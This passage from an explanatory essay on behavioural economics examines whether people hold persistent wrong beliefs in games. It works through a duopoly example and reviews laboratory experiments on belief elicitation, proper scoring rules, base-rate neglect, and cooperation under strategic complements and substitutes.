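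Suppose both firms have long produced 1/4 each because they believe that b = 2, and a consultant then persuades firm 1 that b = 1. If firm 2 keeps its model, firm 1 produces 0.4 and firm 2 produces 0.2 in the new steady state, at a price of 0.4. Firm 1's profit rises from 0.125 to 0.16, and firm 2's falls from 0.125 to 0.08.

Firm 2 has now seen its own output and the price fall together. If it assumes a constant intercept, its old slope of 2 implies that the price should have risen to 0.6, while the correct slope of 1 implies 0.55. Both forecasts are poor, but the correct slope gives the closer one, so a firm with a long record at the old output could eventually adopt the correct slope. The firms would then move to the Nash quantities and earn 1/9 each, less than they earned when both held wrong beliefs.

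Firm 2 might instead decide that demand has fallen. With a new intercept of 0.8, its old slope fits the new price exactly, so it has no reason to change its belief about b. If it instead assumes a constant intercept and allows any slope, then in the line that best fits its record, the price rises by 2 for each extra unit it sells. That line is further from the truth than the firm's old model.

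## What experiments show

Experiments can test whether real people hold on to wrong beliefs in these ways. In a laboratory, researchers set the payoffs and record every action, so they know what a correct belief would be. But they have to ask players what they believe or infer it from their choices.

### Forecasting the same opponent sixty times

In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) had 28 students play the following game 60 times in fixed pairs. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column, and each point is worth five cents.

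| | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| Red | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

Player 1 does better when the colours match and player 2 when they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, each chooses Green 40% of the time. A player can always tell from her own payoff which colour her opponent chose. Before each round, each player wrote down how likely she thought her opponent was to choose each colour and earned up to ten cents for an accurate forecast.

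Nyarko and Schotter compared these forecasts with those of fictitious play, which uses the average of the opponent's past choices. That average soon settles because each new round counts for less, but the players' forecasts kept swinging. The two sets of forecasts differed by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 100. The gap was about as large in the last 20 rounds as in the first 20.

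The players mostly acted on the forecasts they wrote down. Their choices were best replies to those forecasts about 75% of the time, but to fictitious-play forecasts only about 55% of the time. Random choices would be best replies 50% of the time.

A forecast that departs from the past average is not necessarily wrong. In the A-or-B game, two players who relied on past averages kept switching together and never scored. But in this experiment, the departures brought little or no benefit. The players earned $4.26 on average for their forecasts, while fictitious play would have earned them $4.43 and writing 50% in every round would have earned $4.50. The stated forecasts were slightly better as a guide to play. A player who always best-replied to them would have averaged 4.19 points a round, compared with 4.15 for one who best-replied to the fictitious-play forecasts.

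These players kept making errors, but they did not hold the kind of fixed false belief that most of the equilibrium concepts describe. They may have followed hunches because they thought they could forecast better than a simple average. They may also have picked a colour first and then written a forecast to justify it. Trying to read one particular opponent cannot fully explain the errors, because forecasts were no more accurate among another 28 students who changed partners every round.

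A payoff advantage is also unlikely to explain why the errors lasted. The two players' payoffs always add up to 8, and in such games no biased belief can raise a player's payoff in a biased-belief equilibrium.

### How payment can distort a stated belief

Researchers usually pay for forecasts according to a scoring rule, a formula that calculates the payment from the forecast and the outcome. Palfrey and Wang (2009) compared three such rules in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*.

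| Rule | Score if Green | Score if Red |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 − (1 − p)² | 1 − p² |
| Logarithmic | 1 + 0.45 ln p | 1 + 0.45 ln(1 − p) |
| Linear | p | 1 − p |

Someone who really thinks that the probability of Green is π expects a quadratic score of

1 − π(1 − p)² − (1 − π)p².

Her expected score is highest at p = π, so she earns the most on average by reporting her true belief. Economists call a rule with this property proper. The logarithmic rule is also proper, but the linear rule is not. Under the linear rule, a person who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects a score of 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when she claims to be certain (p = 1).

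Proper scoring rules reward truthful forecasts only if people care solely about their average earnings. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast of 50% guarantees a score of 0.75, while a truthful forecast of 80% scores either 0.96 or 0.36. If a person who believes the chance is 80% dislikes risk enough to value money by its square root, her best forecast is about 74%. Risk aversion therefore pulls forecasts towards 50% and can hide part of a bias, but it cannot explain why so many forecasts in Nyarko and Schotter's experiment were extreme.

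A player who also has money at stake in the game has another reason to misreport. In the game above, when player 1 chooses Green, she earns 30 cents if her opponent also chooses Green and 15 cents if he chooses Red. By overstating the chance of Red, she earns more for her forecast when he chooses Red, which offsets some of her loss in the game. A researcher could easily mistake this hedging for pessimism. Nyarko and Schotter kept the forecast payments small, at no more than $6 in total, compared with average earnings of $15 from the game.

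Asking players to state their beliefs can also change how they play. In *Stated Beliefs versus Inferred Beliefs*, Rutström and Wilcox (2009) found this effect in a similar repeated game when they used a scoring rule to elicit beliefs, but only in early rounds and only for players whose own payoffs were strongly asymmetric.

### Players against observers

People with no stake in a game might forecast it differently from its players. Palfrey and Wang recruited 48 students, had them play Nyarko and Schotter's game for ten rounds, then showed them records of seven of the original pairs. For each pair, the students saw the first five rounds and forecast the next five one at a time, learning the result after each. The table compares their forecasts with those the original players made about each other in the same rounds.

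| | Player 1 chooses Green | Player 2 chooses Green | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 42.9% | 55.7% | – |
| Opponent's forecast | 53.0% | 44.3% | 0.03 |
| Observers, quadratic rule | 48.8% | 45.7% | 0.30 |
| Observers, logarithmic rule | 47.4% | 47.7% | 0.31 |
| Observers, linear rule | 51.7% | 39.8% | −0.17 |

The last column shows how many percentage points the actual frequency of Green rises for each percentage point increase in the forecast. Perfect forecasts would score 1 and uninformative ones would score 0. The players' forecasts contained almost no information about what their opponents would choose. Players gave Green a chance of 10% or less in 16 cases and 90% or more in 20 cases. In both groups, their opponents chose Green half the time.

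Heller and Winter cite this experiment as evidence that players' beliefs are systematically biased. The players' average forecasts were on the wrong side of 50% for both roles, but Palfrey and Wang report that the differences from actual play were not statistically significant. The observers under the quadratic rule erred in the same direction, so having a stake in the game cannot fully explain the error.

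There is stronger evidence that observers paid by a proper scoring rule forecast better than the players did. This may be because the observers did not also have to choose moves. But they also came from a different university, received slightly different instructions, and could not give forecasts below 10% or above 90%. When Palfrey and Wang removed this limit for another group of observers, the forecasts were as extreme as the players', but accuracy did not change significantly.

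### Feedback that mixes several games

The students in these experiments had a clear record of one game. In *Feedback Spillover and Analogy-based Expectations*, Huck, Jehiel and Rutter (2011) instead had people play several games and varied what they learned about their opponents' past choices.

Some participants saw only totals across all the games, and their behaviour settled on an analogy-based expectation equilibrium, in which players apply such totals to each game. This is not very surprising, since they couldn't separate the games. Others received the figures for each game. Nash equilibrium described their long-run behaviour better when the figures were easy to read, but analogy-based expectation equilibrium did when the same information was hard to read. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning spillover and analogy-based expectations*, suggests that people who can't easily read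 the results game by game get a more immediate impression of the totals.

Missing data therefore cannot be the only cause of averaging. A firm belief that opponents behave the same way in every game doesn't explain it well either, because a player who held that belief would combine the figures however clearly they were presented. The effort of reading the record is a simpler explanation. It also suggests that making the record easier to read would reduce averaging, which is easy to do at least when someone else compiles the statistics.

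### Two hundred rounds of evidence

In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) tested how long a common mistake persists when there is plenty of evidence against it. Participants had no opponent, so the experiment can't show how two learners affect each other, but it avoids the complication that an opponent might change her behaviour.

The computer picks one of 100 projects, of which 15 are successes and 85 are failures, and runs a test that is right 80% of the time. On average, 12 of the successes and 17 of the failures would test positive, so a project that tests positive has a 12/29, or 41%, chance of being a success. Many people put this chance at 80% because they ignore how rare successes are, a mistake known as base-rate neglect.

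Participants repeated this task for 200 rounds. After each round they saw the test result and whether the project was a success, and a list of all past results stayed on the screen. They stated their beliefs in each of the first 100 rounds and in every tenth round after that. An accurate belief gave them the best chance of winning $25, and otherwise they received only their fee for turning up. Because there were only two possible payments, people who dislike risk had no reason to move their answers towards 50%.

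One group of 64 knew the success rate and the accuracy of the test, while another group of 64 had to learn from the results alone. Other groups received extra help.

| Group | Average belief after a positive test, round 200 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41% |
| Knew the rates | 54% |
| Did not know the rates | 46% |
| Knew the rates, and heard after round 1 if their answer was wrong | 43% |
| Knew the rates, and saw a running summary of results | 44% |
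| Did not know the rates, and saw a running summary | 41% |

People who knew the success rates ended up further from the truth than people who did not. In the first round, 56% of those who knew the rates gave the answers that ignore the success rate completely, and they accounted for the difference between the two main groups. In the long run, the average belief of the rest did not differ from that of people who did not know the rates.

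The evidence was strong enough to correct them. A participant would see about 59 positive tests in 200 rounds. By Bayes' rule, such a record would typically favour 41% over 80% by more than a million to one, so even someone strongly convinced of 80% at the start should have abandoned it.

Many participants seem not to have studied the record. In another version of the experiment, participants could lock in their answers for all remaining rounds and stop watching. Only half of those who knew the rates watched for more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those who didn't know them. Esponda and colleagues estimate that inattention and excessive confidence in the first answer contributed about equally to the difference between the two main groups.

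This supports the idea that a wrong model lasts because its holder ignores data that seem useless. It fits less well with theories in which a player can never doubt her model, since a single message led most people to start learning. Some participants may also have stuck to their first answer to seem consistent, and the message would have given them an excuse to change it.

Esponda and colleagues also studied a voting task where people misunderstood when their vote would matter. Those who knew the relevant probabilities again chose worse in the long run than those who did not. The difference disappeared when a more complicated description of the options made people less confident. People therefore seem most likely to keep a mistake when the problem looks easy.

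Even without a misleading first impression, people can draw different models from the same evidence. *Extracting Models From Data Sets* (Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants were, on average, good at finding regularities in data. But participants who saw identical data disagreed about which variables predicted the outcome, and some ignored relevant variables or used irrelevant ones. Two firms with the same market records could plausibly disagree in this way, although this experiment did not involve a game either.

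### Buyers who see only what they buy

In the trading example described earlier, a buyer who ignored the link between an object's value and the seller's decision offered too much if she saw every value, and too little if she saw only the values of objects she had bought. *Recency, Records and Recaps* reports a test of this distinction in a similar trading problem, using an extra treatment in which participants also learned the value of items they had failed to get. If participants had based their offers on mistaken beliefs about those items, the extra information should have changed their offers, but it had very little effect.

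The paper instead stresses how heavily participants relied on recent results, which is risky when a single result reveals little about whether an offer is good. In the trading example, an offer of 0.4 brings a gain of up to 0.4 in 40% of rounds and nothing in the rest. An offer of 0.6 brings the same gains just as often, but also a loss of up to 0.2 in 20% of rounds. The higher offer is worse, but a buyer who tried it for five rounds would see no losses about a third of the time. If she remembered only those five rounds, she could keep making poor offers indefinitely without any fixed false belief about the objects she did not buy.

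This result shows that poor offers alone are weak evidence of selection neglect, because a short memory can produce them too. People may still fail to understand selection.

### Cooperation with complements and substitutes

The experiments above test whether people learn from feedback. Biased-belief equilibrium also predicts that cooperation is easier to sustain with strategic complements than with substitutes. Heller and Winter cite *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes* (Potters and Suetens, 2009) in support.

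Earlier experiments had suggested that firms collude more when they set prices than when they set quantities, but the two kinds of game usually differ in other ways too. Potters and Suetens therefore designed games with matching payoffs. Players stayed in the same pairs for a set number of rounds and chose numbers from 0 to 28, with no mention of prices or quantities. The table gives the main benchmarks for the versions in which a higher choice helps the partner, with payoffs calculated from their formulas.

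| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nash choice, and payoff to each | 14, 27.7 | 14, 27.7 |
| Choice that maximises joint payoff, and payoff to each | 25.5, 41.9 | 25.5, 41.9 |
| Best reply to a partner who chooses 25.5, and payoff from it | 17.4, 60.1 | 10.6, 60.1 |
| Payoff to the partner who chose 25.5 | 5.9 | 10.6 |

Cooperation was significantly higher with complements. Some pairs reached full cooperation sooner, but most of the difference came from pairs that never reached it.

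The result is consistent with the prediction but could occur without biased beliefs. Suppose one player raises her choice from 14 to 16, and her partner knows this and best-replies. With complements, the partner moves up to 14.6 and the first player earns 28.3, more than in the Nash equilibrium, whereas with substitutes the partner moves down to 13.4 and the first player earns only 26.0. Potters and Suetens expected more cooperation with complements for this reason. If some people try to cooperate and others best-reply, the average choice will be more cooperative with complements even if everyone's beliefs are correct.

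*Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes* (Mermer, Müller and Suetens, 2021) reports a later experiment with no fixed last round. People at first cooperated more with substitutes than with complements. Mermer and colleagues attribute this to the lower risk of cooperating. In the table above, for example, a player whose partner takes advantage of her still gets 10.6 with substitutes, but only 5.9 with complements. They found that the difference in cooperation did not last, because players with complements were more inclined to follow their partners' cooperative moves.

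These findings seem to weaken the earlier support for biased-belief equilibrium, but they don't refute the theory. It concerns biases that have had time to adapt to a game in which players don't consider future rounds. But people in a long repeated game can cooperate because they fear retaliation, whatever their biases.

### Wishful thinking and a direct test

The theory's other main prediction is that wishful thinking should be more common than pessimism, and several experiments have found something like this. Palfrey and Wang report that in two earlier studies, people deciding whether to contribute to a common project were too optimistic about how much others would contribute. Heller and Winter describe an experiment by Babcock and Loewenstein in which people negotiated as plaintiff or defendant and also predicted the court's actual decision. Their predictions differed significantly depending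 on their role. Heller and Winter also cite four studies of wishful thinking, which they say show a general tendency that varies considerably between settings.

These results have simpler explanations, which don't require the belief to influence anyone else's behaviour. Contributors may assume that other people are like themselves. Negotiators may notice arguments for their own side more readily than arguments against it. People may also enjoy expecting good outcomes.

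The evidence from depression has similar problems. Heller and Winter point to studies in which depressed people judged the chances of good and bad events more realistically than healthy people did in public settings. They suggest that healthy people's errors are partly strategic, and that depression weakens strategic reasoning. But depression affects mood and expectations in many other ways, and these judgements were not about an opponent in a game.

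A more direct test would compare people's beliefs about their own opponent with those about a third party. Someone who is generally optimistic about others should overestimate both. If her bias instead exists because it changes her opponent's behaviour, it should be larger for her opponent than for the third party. In the two-shop example, each owner would believe the rival charged 3 when both shops charged 2, but could correctly report the price at a similar shop on another street.

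Palfrey and Wang's comparison of players with observers resembles this test, but it compares different people's beliefs and uses a game in which a bias can't benefit the player who holds it. The test would be more informative in a game where the players' actions are complements or substitutes. Even then, a person might be more optimistic about her own opponent simply because she has more to hope for.

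Games with opposing differences could help distinguish wishful thinking from strategically useful bias. In the version of matching pennies described earlier, each player gives the other 3 by choosing heads. A wishful player would overestimate how often her opponent chooses heads, while biased-belief equilibrium predicts that she underestimates it. Players would need long experience of the game for such a bias to develop. The experimenter would also have to pay them for either the game or the forecast, chosen at random, so that they could not use a pessimistic forecast to hedge against a low payoff in the game.
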